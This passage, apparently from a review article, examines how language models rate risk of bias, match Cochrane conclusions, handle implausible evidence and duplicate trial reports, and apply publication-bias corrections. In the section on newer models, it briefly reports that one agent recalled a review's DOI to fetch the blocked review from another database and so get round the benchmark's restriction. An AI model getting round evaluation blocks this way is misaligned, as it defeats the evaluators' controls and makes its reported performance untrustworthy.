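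### Letting software apply the rules

If software applies the flowcharts, as in Hevia and colleagues' ROBOTO2, the ratings always follow from the model's answers to the signalling questions. LogiMed-RoB measured how much this would improve accuracy by comparing domain ratings made with and without this step to the reviewers' published ratings.

| Model | Model's own ratings correct | Ratings correct when software applied the flowcharts |
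|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% |

The repair helps weak models a lot but strong ones only a little. Inconsistency affected more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments but lowered its accuracy by only three points. Even if every domain rating followed logically from its answers to the questions, 29% would still differ from the reviewers' ratings, so those answers are now a larger problem than the inconsistency.

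Those answers are hard to correct because the questions require judgment as well as facts. No software rule can settle, for example, whether a patient's hopes probably affected a symptom diary. When two of Hevia and colleagues' experts independently answered the 440 questions for 20 papers, their agreement (κ) was only 0.40, even with "yes" and "probably yes" counted as the same answer.

Some answers depend on a trial's provenance. Cochrane's guidance supports giving experienced trial units the benefit of the doubt about randomisation, as some of its reviewers do. Under the same guidance, reviewers might reasonably answer "probably no" if the team clearly used non-random sequences in other trials at the time. Hevia and colleagues' models chose "no information" too often and may have missed inferences of this kind.

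### Citing the right sentences

LogiMed-RoB's other trials test whether a model bases its rating on the right part of the text. The model received numbered sentences from a paper, picked the relevant ones and rated the risk of bias. The researchers measured the overlap between the model's choice and the reviewers' quotations with the Jaccard similarity *J*, the number of sentences that both chose divided by the number that either chose. They treated an overlap of at least τ = 0.8 as strong and defined two rates:

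Blind guess rate = P(rating correct and *J* < τ)

Reasoning failure rate = P(rating incorrect | *J* ≥ τ)

The blind guess rate is the share of all items that a model rated correctly while citing different evidence from the reviewers. It ranged from 32% for Baichuan M2, a medical model, to 48% for Llama 4 Maverick. The reasoning failure rate is the share of items that a model rated wrongly, out of those where it cited almost the same sentences as the reviewers. It ranged from 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40% for Baichuan M2.

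"Blind guess" is too strong a term. If the reviewers quoted one sentence and a model cited that sentence and one more, *J* would be 0.5, and a correct rating would count as a blind guess. Gemini 3 Flash's blind-guess rate was 46.5% with τ at 0.9 but 3.1% with τ at 0.1, so when its rating was correct, it had almost always cited at least one of the reviewers' sentences.

The reviewers' quotations aren't always the best evidence either. In a trial of doxycycline for a skin disease, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rated the risk from incomplete data as low, citing two sentences about how the investigators handled missing data and which patients they analysed. The reviewers quoted text about how many patients the trial planned to recruit. The model's evidence looks more relevant, but its rating counted as a blind guess because the quotations didn't overlap.

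Correct ratings are weak evidence of reasoning on this part of the benchmark because a model could rate most items correctly by always answering "low". The researchers' accuracy figures for each rating imply that about 72% of the items were low risk. One model did worse than that, with at most 64% accuracy, in an experiment that varied how much text it received.

In the same experiment, accuracy fell to 61% when the model received only the sentences that the reviewers had quoted. The researchers suggest that the quotations leave out context. Missing context may also explain some "reasoning failures". In their printed example, the reviewers quoted only a sentence acknowledging that a diabetes drug trial was open-label, meaning that people knew who had which treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the same sentence but rated the risk high, while the reviewers rated it low. The reviewers may have reasoned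 that knowing the treatment could hardly affect the trial's blood measurements, but that reasoning does not appear in the quotation.

### Reading or remembering

A model could also get a rating right without using the text, because it saw the trial or the published rating in training. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tested for this kind of memory with a simpler question, whether a trial had met its primary endpoint, using the 250 cancer trials from Koechli and colleagues' work on spin.

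Three models judged each trial from its title and abstract, from the title alone, and from the DOI alone. A DOI identifies an article online but doesn't state the trial's result. The models also judged abstracts edited so that a trial that had met its endpoint appeared to have failed, or the reverse, both with and without the article's real DOI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For an edited abstract, the correct answer is the one that matches the edited result.

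| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Edited title and abstract | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Edited title and abstract with real DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The models almost always answered according to the abstract, even when it contradicted the real result. Adding the real DOI lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, or two or three trials. If the models had memorized the true results, this rarely led them to contradict a plain statement in the abstract.

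The models did have some information beyond the abstract. Given only a DOI, Claude was right for 63% of the trials, while always answering "positive" would have been right for 58%. Its answers were more informative than that small difference suggests, because it called 63% of the positive trials positive and only 37% of the negative ones. A "positive" from Claude was therefore evidence of about 2.3 decibans that the trial was positive. Claude need not have remembered particular trials to do this, because a DOI can reveal the journal and sometimes the year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same publisher and year, to separate the two explanations.

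Titles revealed more about the results. Few titles stated the outcome, since Windisch had to edit only 13 of the 250 to reverse the results. A model that knew those 13 results and answered "positive" for the rest would have been right at most 64% of the time, well below the 79% to 88% that the models achieved. The models must have recognised some trials or inferred the result from clues such as the disease and the treatment. Inference is plausible because Koyun found that Claude Sonnet 5 could predict results fairly well without knowing the drug.

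Models may rely more on memory when rating risk of bias than they did in this test, because the text is often less explicit. An abstract often states that a trial met its endpoint, but a paper rarely states that its missing data caused bias. LogiMed-RoB takes its trials and ratings from published reviews and public datasets, so the models may have seen some of the answers. Remembering them could raise a model's accuracy. It could also lower the model's consistency if the model recalled the published rating for a domain but answered the signalling questions from the text.

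Windisch's method would work for risk of bias too. An experimenter could edit the report of the well-run flu trial to say that the patients knew which treatment they were taking, and change nothing else. A model that based its ratings on the methods described in the report would change its answers about blinding and perhaps its rating for measurement of the outcome, but not its rating for randomisation. If the model were repeating the published ratings or relying on the sponsor's name, which is the same in both versions, none of its answers would change.

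Errors in published reviews offer another check. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* examined ratings from the older tool for 10,103 trials and found that 12% did not follow Cochrane's handbook. A model that reads the papers and applies the handbook should disagree with many of those ratings. If a model instead reproduced them much more often than it made similar errors on previously unrated trials, it would probably be recalling the published ratings. An ordinary accuracy score, which compares the model's ratings with the published ones, would count the reproduced errors as correct.

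## Do models give weak and duplicate studies less weight when they combine evidence?

A model may rate a trial as unreliable and still give it full weight in its conclusion. Suppose a user gives a model two trials of the flu drug, a rigorous one that found no benefit and the unblinded one with the dropouts, in which patients recovered two days sooner. Rating the second trial correctly helps the user only if the model then relies more on the first. If the model also receives a second report of the unblinded trial, it should give the duplicate little extra weight. To test whether models use their ratings, researchers have mostly compared the models' conclusions with those of systematic reviews. They have only recently tested duplicate reports.

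### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome, such as the risk of cholera after two years, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, as full text for 114 of the 329 articles and as abstracts for the rest. It then picks one of five answers:

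- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, when the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion
- insufficient data, when no study had enough data to analyse

The researchers kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The model doesn't have to search for anything, so most errors should come from how it reads and combines the studies.

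Polzak and colleagues found that the best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Within a model family, accuracy rose substantially between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters but little after that. Models that reason before answering had no consistent advantage, and further training on medical text usually lowered accuracy.

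The models also matched Cochrane reviewers more often at each higher level of certainty in the evidence. Reviewers rate certainty with GRADE, a scale of high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses levels for problems such as risk of bias, conflicting results, wide confidence intervals or suspected publication bias. The models also did better when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and on 41% of those where none did.

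In a second prompt, Polzak and colleagues told the models to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, and grade it before answering. This helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. They conclude that, unlike human experts, all the models lack scepticism toward low-quality findings.

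### Is a lack of scepticism the cause?

Some of the errors fit this description. In one trial, fatigue fell significantly more with the drug doxepin than with a placebo (P = .02). The reviewers thought 12 patients were too few to support a conclusion, but DeepSeek R1 answered that fatigue was lower with doxepin. No model gave the reviewers' answer. Another trial compared daily coronavirus tests with isolation for pupils and staff exposed to the virus. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain, partly because staff test results were missing from about a fifth of the schools. DeepSeek V3 had the full text but answered "no difference" without mentioning the missing data.

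Other errors show too much caution or a failure to pool results. Three studies of resuscitation by untrained bystanders each found no significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. When the reviewers pooled the studies, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (interval 1% to 46%). A model given the three studies answered "no difference". Its mistake was to overlook that non-significant results can become significant when pooled, not to trust a weak study too much. DeepSeek R1 made a similar mistake about a drug for memory problems in multiple sclerosis. It answered "uncertain" because one trial was significant and the other was not, although the two trials together showed an effect.

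MedEvidence can also assign different correct answers to the same data, depending on how reviewers describe them. Suppose a flu trial finds that patients recovered half a day sooner, with an interval from 2.4 days later to 3.4 days sooner. One reviewer might report "no significant difference", which MedEvidence would record as "no difference", while another might call the effect uncertain, which it would record as "uncertain effect". Models with at least 40% accuracy often confused these two answers and rarely chose "uncertain effect". Their reluctance to choose it is a weakness, because a wide interval is poor evidence that two treatments are equivalent. But the benchmark counts "no difference" as correct whenever the reviewers drew that conclusion from a wide interval.

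The categories also help explain why accuracy rose with certainty. Nearly all the questions with the answer "uncertain effect" concern evidence of low or very low certainty, so a model that avoids this answer will do worst on such evidence, even if it can't tell strong studies from weak ones. When reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the recorded answer is "lower", so a model that answered "uncertain effect" because it judged the evidence too weak would also lose points.

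The comparison between questions whose studies agreed with the review and questions whose studies disagreed is partly circular, because a study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer when shown that study alone. If a question has only one study and DeepSeek V3 misreads it, the study counts as disagreeing with the review, and the same misreading makes the model's answer wrong.

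The version that Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference adds a 25th model and a comparison with people. Three outside clinicians, who spent about ten minutes on each question, matched the reviews on 65% to 75% of 20 questions and averaged 72%. Even if all 60 of their answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 83%, which includes DeepSeek V3's score. The clinicians agreed with one another only moderately (κ = 0.43), so other experts might not share some of the judgements behind the reviewers' conclusions. Polzak and colleagues don't report whether the clinicians did better than the models on low-certainty questions. They contrast the models' scepticism with that of experts, but these experts are the reviewers, whose conclusions always count as correct because they are the answer key.

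The second prompt's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Its grading table ranks studies mainly by type, with randomised trials above cohort studies and expert opinion at the bottom. Cochrane reviews of treatments consist largely of randomised trials, so most of the studies would receive similar grades. The table barely covers the reviewers' reasons for doubt, such as missing data or assessors who knew which treatment patients had received. The models also had to answer from their own summaries of the studies, which could have left out the details they needed.

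Some of the errors come from the scoring. An answer had to match one of the five options exactly, and DeepSeek V3 lost a point on a question about newborn deaths because it wrote the correct word, "lower", in bold. Several models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, rose from 45% to 63% when the prompt included three worked examples, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 62% to 57%.

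MedEvidence shows that models from 2024 and 2025 often reached different conclusions from Cochrane's when given the same studies. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from giving weak studies too much weight. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single study, where there were no other studies to weigh it against.

### Newer models

GPT-oss-120B, the model added in the 2026 version, did not score higher than DeepSeek V3. There seem to be no published MedEvidence scores for the leading models of late 2026, so we can't assume the 37% figure applies to them.

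In June 2026, Jung, Diniz and colleagues published a larger test of newer systems, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions, and the eight models and research agents also had to find the evidence online themselves. The researchers' software blocked the reviews and anything published after them, because agents look for shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, recalled a review's DOI and used it to fetch the article from another database until they closed that route.

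Jung and colleagues split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. They gave each agent an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the accuracy of its facts with how many of the reviewers' conclusions it covered. The best agent, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. Giving the agents access to the reviews raised their scores by 0.020 to 0.172. Consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, scored only 0.361 to 0.522 even though they could find the reviews.

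Strict marking lowers these scores but can't fully explain them. A true statement that the review doesn't mention counts against an agent's accuracy. Two medical experts who marked the same facts for accuracy also agreed only 69% of the time. The agents may also have missed relevant studies, as research agents did in earlier tests, so a low score doesn't show that they weighed the studies badly.

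### GRADE ratings and types of study

Asking a model for a GRADE rating would test its judgement of a whole body of evidence more directly. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, come closest. They had GPT-4o extract a question, an answer and one of five evidence-quality labels from each of 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. GPT-5 then chose the right label 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. But the models saw only the question, without the abstract or the studies, so they had to remember or guess how good the evidence was, and a careful human reviewer would also do badly at that.

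The same test offers some evidence that models sometimes admit ignorance. Wang and Chen's precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5 answered "no evidence" about 1,300 times, although that was the right answer to only 1,054 questions. It answered "yes" less often than it should have. Wang and Chen say that GPT-5 tends to give confident answers and underestimate uncertainty, but its main problem was that it expressed doubt about the wrong questions. Only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct.

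Wang and Chen also tested whether models distinguish between levels of evidence in treatment guidelines. The American Heart Association labels the evidence behind each recommendation A (several randomised trials or meta-analyses), B (moderate-quality evidence, randomised or not) or C (limited data or expert opinion). GPT-4o-mini read each recommendation and rated its evidence from 1 to 5, giving averages of about 4.1 to 4.2 for level A, about 3.9 for level B and 3.6 to 3.8 for level C. The order is right, but about half a point is a very small gap between repeated trials and expert opinion. Within level B, GPT-4o-mini did not clearly separate randomised from non-randomised evidence, which isn't necessarily an error because the guideline places both at the same level.

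Observational studies are prone to confounding, so a model should usually prefer a randomised trial when the two conflict. Wang and Chen asked whether each review had reported such a conflict. GPT-5 did very badly at identifying the reviews that had (F1 of 0.13), but again it was working from memory. No one appears to have published the simpler experiment of giving a model a trial and a cohort study that disagree, then swapping their designs while keeping the results the same.

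Developers can also build the preference into a system. When references conflict, *Med-R²* (2025), a system for answering medical questions from retrieved documents, gives priority to randomised trials, then cohort studies, then case-control studies and case reports. This hierarchy is a reasonable default, but on its own it would rank the unblinded flu trial above an excellent cohort study.

Appraising one paper is a different skill from reconciling several. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts on structured tasks with individual papers, but it lists areas that still need work, including identifying contradictions.

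### When the supplied evidence is absurd

Low-quality evidence is hard to study because experts disagree about how far to trust it. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (January 2026) by giving models evidence that nobody should believe. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with one of four substitutes: a made-up word, a real treatment for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. They changed nothing else in the reports.

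None of the nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to answer. Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the false treatments, so they had some relevant knowledge. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Up to 80% of the explanations involving a toxic substance showed no sign that the model had noticed anything odd. Some models noticed the problem but explained it away. One suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat material, possibly one that the body can absorb.

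Mo and colleagues used a sceptical prompt to tell the models to question whether claims were plausible and to lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak or implausible. The models then answered "uncertain" more often, but each model's rate was less than 13 percentage points higher for the false treatments than for the real ones. Telling the models to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Mo and colleagues also tried adding another model's warning about implausible evidence, and asking for an answer from memory before showing the reports. Both helped slightly, but they tested them only on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

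Following the supplied evidence can be reasonable, and Mo and colleagues don't claim otherwise. New drugs often have strange names, so a model has no reason to reject a trial of "blirbex". The multiple-choice instructions also defined "higher" as meaning that the evidence shows a higher outcome, so a model could correctly answer "higher" even if the report was false. The correct answer to 46% of the questions was "no difference", which is quite believable when a treatment such as a bowling ball is compared with a placebo.

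The response is wrong when the user is asking whether the treatment works and the model already has strong reasons to think it doesn't. Suppose the odds that heroin cures an infection are one to a million, or minus 60 decibans. A positive trial like the flu drug's adds 12 decibans, so two such trials raise the total to minus 36, or odds of about 1 to 4,000. The text is much more likely to contain an error or a forgery than to describe a real cure. A good answer would report what the trials appear to have found and warn that the reports can't be right as they stand.

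Models also followed the text when Windisch edited cancer abstracts, but that looked like a strength because they were asked what the abstracts reported. Mo and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly supplied evidence can override a model's prior knowledge. It reveals little about how models treat flawed methods, because the altered reports kept the original trials' methods.

### Counting one trial twice

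Duplicate reports can mislead a reader even if each one is sound. A large trial often produces a main paper and several others on subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. These can add useful detail but not independent confirmation of the main result.

Suppose a trial finds an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the first number by the second gives z = 2.0, which is just past the usual threshold for significance. If a reader takes a second report of the trial for a new trial with the same result, the pooled effect is still 0.30, but the standard error appears to fall by a factor of √2:

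z = 0.30 / (0.15 / √2) = 2.8

The error matters most when there is other evidence. The table adds a second trial of the same size that found no effect, and weights every supposed trial equally.

| Evidence combined | Pooled effect | Standard error | z | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.30 | 0.150 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| First trial counted twice | 0.30 | 0.106 | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| First trial and null trial | 0.15 | 0.106 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
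| First trial counted twice, and null trial | 0.20 | 0.087 | 2.3 | 0.02 |

The two trials together are inconclusive when each is counted once, but counting the first one twice makes the treatment appear to work. Similarly, counting the flu drug's positive trial twice would give it 24 decibans instead of 12, and raise belief from 20% to 98% when it should rise only to 80%.

### Recognising a second report without discounting it

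In October 2026, Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested for this error in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. They built 14 "families", each with a fixed medical claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions. They designed three of the original families specifically to test duplicate reports. In one, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the initial evidence is the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

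The researchers tested recognition and use in separate conversations. To test recognition, they showed the model both additions and asked which one provided independent evidence. They asked this five times with the additions in each order. To test use, they showed the model the initial evidence with one addition and asked how well the evidence supported the claim. The model could also mark the addition as independent corroboration.

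GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in 10 of 10 calls in each of the three families. But when it assessed the evidence as a whole, it marked the second report of the same trial as independent corroboration in 5 of 5 calls in every family. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B did the same in the two families where it gave valid assessments, and Ministral-3-8B did so in one. Gemma3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B didn't pass the recognition test in any family.

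GPT-5.5 treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged in all 45 calls where the added item was an exact copy of the earlier evidence or where nothing was added, so it was not simply counting documents. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment on repeated claims, identical tables swayed other models. GPT-5.5 avoided that error, but a new title and different text about the same patients misled it.

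The gap between the two tasks may partly come from their wording. The recognition prompt defines independent evidence as evidence from a different study, which excludes follow-up reports and secondary analyses. The assessment prompt has no such definition, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean a further publication that supports the claim. In a later check on the kidney disease family, the researchers added a general rule that reports of the same trial are not independent. GPT-5.5 then avoided the mistake in all five calls, but Qwen3-4B still made it.

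This explanation doesn't fully excuse the error, since a patient or doctor who asks about a drug won't define independence either. But the mark alone doesn't show that the extra report changed GPT-5.5's conclusion. Krishna and colleagues collected scores from 0 to 100 for how strongly the evidence supported each claim, but they didn't use them to measure the error, because a second report can legitimately add detail. It is therefore still unclear whether GPT-5.5 becomes too confident, as in the arithmetic above.

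### Grouping reports by study

Krishna and colleagues then tried a remedy on two new families, one about early treatment for HIV and one about lung cancer. They gave the models labels showing which reports belonged to the same trial, and told them to group the reports by trial before judging. GPT-5.5 had wrongly credited the second report in 4 of 5 calls in each family, but with the instruction it did so in none. It still credited the independent trial every time, so it hadn't become reluctant to credit reports in general.

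Among the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B made the error in 5 of 5 calls in both the lung cancer and HIV families, with or without the instruction. With the instruction, Ministral-3-8B's errors on lung cancer fell from 5 of 5 calls to none, but it gave no valid answers for the second HIV report. Llama-3.1-8B did not make the error on HIV without the instruction, and its grouped answers on lung cancer were invalid.

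The sample is very small. Only five of the 14 families test duplicate reports on their own. Most of the others test whether a model ignores evidence about the wrong patients or notices a conflicting result, and GPT-5.5 did both consistently. The repeated calls show that a model's answer to a given question is stable, but they don't add new cases, so GPT-5.5's 15 errors in 15 calls amount to three errors in three families. The researchers chose trials with clear links between reports, so these families weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, three errors in three families would be compatible with a true error rate as low as 29%.

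The remedy also requires knowing which reports describe the same study. Software can do much of this matching. Krishna and colleagues cite Aggregator, a 2020 tool that uses PubMed data to find articles that probably describe the same registered trial. A search system could run such a tool first and pass the grouped reports to the model. Unregistered trials and most observational studies have no registration number to match, so a person or a model would have to compare their locations, dates and numbers of participants.

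## Can models correct a meta-analysis for missing and selectively reported results?

Grouping reports by trial stops a language model from counting one trial twice, but unpublished trials are still missing. Several statistical methods estimate how including them would change a meta-analysis, and current language models can write and run the code for any of these methods. The models also need to judge whether a method suits the studies, but hardly anyone has tested whether they can. Reviewers can avoid some of the estimation by searching trial registries for missing results, and language models have done well at part of that work.

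### Pooling three trials

Suppose three trials of the flu drug measure how much it improves symptoms, in standard deviations. Each result has a z of 2, so each is barely significant.

| Patients | Effect | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 400 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 64 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 25 |

Inverse-variance pooling, the usual way to combine trials, weights each effect by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The weights add up to 489, and the pooled effect is

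(400 × 0.10 + 64 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.40) / 489 = 0.135

The pooled estimate has a standard error of 1/√489 = 0.045, which gives a z of 3.0. Together, the three borderline results are fairly strong evidence that the drug works, provided the trials are unbiased, all estimate the same effect, and are the only ones anyone ran.

A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials. It adds an estimate of that variation to every trial's variance, which makes the weights more equal. With one common formula, the pooled effect rises to 0.18 because the two smaller trials get more weight. If selective publication has distorted the small trials most, the random-effects result is further from the truth.

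### The funnel plot and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the pooled effect at the top, and small ones scatter more widely below. If nothing is missing, the scatter should be about equal on both sides. If small studies with poor results went unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty. In the flu example, the effects get larger as the trials get smaller.

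Egger's test measures this drift by fitting a line to the studies, with more weight on the precise ones:

effect = a + b × standard error

The test checks whether the slope, b, differs from zero. The line through the three flu trials fits perfectly, with a = 0 and b = 2, but the p-value depends on how the software handles scatter around the line. If the software treats the trials' standard errors as correct, p is 0.08. If it estimates the scatter from the three points, it finds none, and p is practically zero.

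*Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis in economics, uses a common scale for interpreting the slope. Publication bias is "little to modest" if the test isn't significant or the slope is below 1, and severe if the test is significant and the slope is above 2. On this scale, the flu trials fall in the mildest class under one software setting and on the border of the most severe class under the other.

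Three studies are far too few for either p-value to mean much. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) follows a common rule of testing only when there are at least ten studies.

Even with many studies, a slope doesn't prove publication bias, because small studies can have larger effects for other reasons. The trial with 100 patients may have enrolled sicker people, who had more to gain, or its nurses may have made sure everyone took every dose. Investigators who correctly expect a large effect also tend to plan smaller trials, since they need fewer patients to detect it.

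### Four corrections and four answers

Trim and fill removes the small studies with the most extreme effects until the rest look symmetrical, and finds their centre. It then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each. In the flu example, the common version removes the two smaller trials, finds a centre of 0.10 and adds mirror images at −0.05 and −0.20, which gives a corrected effect of 0.10. The method assumes that the missing studies had the lowest effects. It can fail if journals select for statistical significance instead, or if the true effect varies a lot between studies.

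PET, the precision-effect test, uses the same line as Egger's test. Its corrected effect is the intercept, a, the effect the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero. The reasoning is that if a drug does nothing and journals publish only significant results in its favour, the published effects will average 2.34 standard errors, so they will lie along a line through zero. The flu trials lie on such a line, so the PET estimate is zero.

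If the drug does work, large trials will usually find a significant effect anyway, so selection hardly distorts their results. A curve that flattens out for the most precise studies should then fit better than a straight line. PEESE produces such a curve by replacing the standard error in the equation with its square, and it gives an estimate of 0.08 for the flu trials. In the combined method, PET-PEESE, analysts use the PEESE estimate if the PET estimate is significantly above zero, and otherwise keep the PET estimate. For the flu trials, they would keep PET's estimate of zero. PET and PEESE both fail when small studies have larger effects for reasons other than selection, and they work poorly when the studies are all about the same size.

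A selection model starts with a rule for how a study's p-value affects its chance of publication, such as the earlier journal's rule of accepting every positive trial and one null trial in ten. The analyst then finds the effect that would make the published results most likely. The studies can usually help estimate how often null results are published, but the flu example contains no null results. If the analyst assumes that journals never publish them, the best-fitting effect is about −2 standard deviations, which would mean the drug is extremely harmful. The estimate goes wrong because, under that assumption, published trials of even a useless drug would have an average z of 2.34, while the three trials in the example each have a z of only 2.

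| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.135 |
| Trim and fill | 0.10 |
| PEESE | 0.08 |
| PET | 0 |
| Selection model with no null results published | about −2 |

A model that ran PET and reported that the drug has no effect would be as overconfident as one that reported the pooled result without a warning. If the trials' standard errors are right, PET's 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.17, which includes the uncorrected estimate of 0.135.

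### A correction that made the answer worse

Analysts can rarely check a correction, because they don't know the missing results. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* uses a collection of antidepressant trials that allows this check, because it includes 12 unpublished comparisons that reviewers had recovered, along with 71 published ones. All 83 comparisons together give an effect of 0.248 standard deviations. The published ones alone give 0.31, which overstates the effect by about 0.06.

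PET reduced the published estimate to 0.03, which is more than three times as far from the full result as the uncorrected estimate. Even if a model ran PET correctly on the published trials, its answer to users would therefore be that antidepressants hardly work. Another method, p-curve, uses only the significant results and raised the published estimate to 0.35.

This result comes from one set of trials, and PET did well in the same paper's simulations when the selection was simple. The researchers' own method gave 0.22, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.30, which includes the full result. It uses outside information about how untreated patients fare. If sicker patients benefit more from a drug, and the placebo groups in published trials are sicker than eligible patients in general, this suggests that trials with larger effects were more likely to be published. The method needs a reliable figure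 for untreated patients, so it can't always be used. For example, the researchers didn't correct results for self-rated sleep quality because the trials had used 21 different scales.

### Extracting the numbers

Every correction needs an effect and a standard error from each study. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* tested five models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on 43 psychology papers. Their accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 91.3% and was higher for facts the papers stated outright than for facts that had to be inferred. Standard errors often have to be inferred, because many papers give only a confidence interval, a p-value or the standard deviation of each group. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* tested the older models Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on trials. Prompts written for the specific task retrieved up to 15% more of the relevant data, with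 the clearest benefit for statistical results.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR, a system that automates several steps of a systematic review, extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. If errors are independent, otto-SR would have a 65% chance of getting all six numbers for the flu trials right, and a 24% chance of getting all 20 right for ten trials. The researchers would have chances of 26% and 1%.

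A wrong standard error distorts a correction more than it distorts ordinary pooling, because it changes both the study's weight and its position along the regression line. Suppose a model reads the largest flu trial's interval, "0.10 ± 0.098," and records 0.098 as the standard error, when it is half the width of the 95% interval. The pooled effect rises from 0.135 to 0.19, which makes the drug look better, while the PET estimate falls from 0 to −0.18, which makes it look harmful.

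### Running the calculation

Chatbots are not fully reliable when they do the statistics themselves. In *Large language models are comparable with commonly used statistical software*, Salzmann, Ramadanov and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.1 the data from two orthopaedic meta-analyses and told it exactly which formulas to use. Despite the title, three of the seven results had major errors, mostly where the trials disagreed. For one hip score, ChatGPT's pooled effect was within 0.01 of the correct value. But it put I², the share of the variation that chance can't explain, at 0% instead of 69%, so a reader would have concluded that the trials agreed.

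A later test by some of the same researchers went better. Ramadanov, Jaeger and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses*, had GPT-5 recalculate more than 40 pooled estimates from seven analyses that were more complicated. Most of its results were close to a statistician's, but the differences were larger where the trials varied widely or the data tables were inconsistent. Neither study compared corrections for publication bias.

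Developers can avoid most of these errors by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a review system in which Claude models screen studies and extract data, and established packages in the programming language R do the statistics. The system then copies the results from R's output files into the manuscript instead of having the model reproduce them from memory.

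### Do automated reviews check for publication bias?

Some do, but their developers have tested this step much less than screening or extraction. The validation of otto-SR covered screening, extraction, risk-of-bias ratings and an update of 12 Cochrane reviews. None of these tasks measured how well it detects or corrects for publication bias. The system did find 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had 64, and the updates made two results newly significant and one no longer significant. A better search recovers studies that reviewers overlooked or that appeared after their search, but not those that nobody published. (Its agreement on RoB 2 ratings, an AC2 of 0.98, is far higher than in most earlier tests, perhaps partly because the researchers had first adjudicated the original reviewers' ratings.)

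Lin and Yeh's system makes funnel plots, runs Egger's test and applies trim and fill. It displays a warning if there are fewer than ten studies. This warning is a simple form of the judgement that models need, but it comes from a line of code, not a model. Lin and Yeh report no data on the system's accuracy.

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared its system's results with a human meta-analysis of whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people. The system uses GPT-5.4 mini to find and read studies, and it runs the statistics, including Egger's test and trim and fill, with fixed code.

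| | Human reviewers | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
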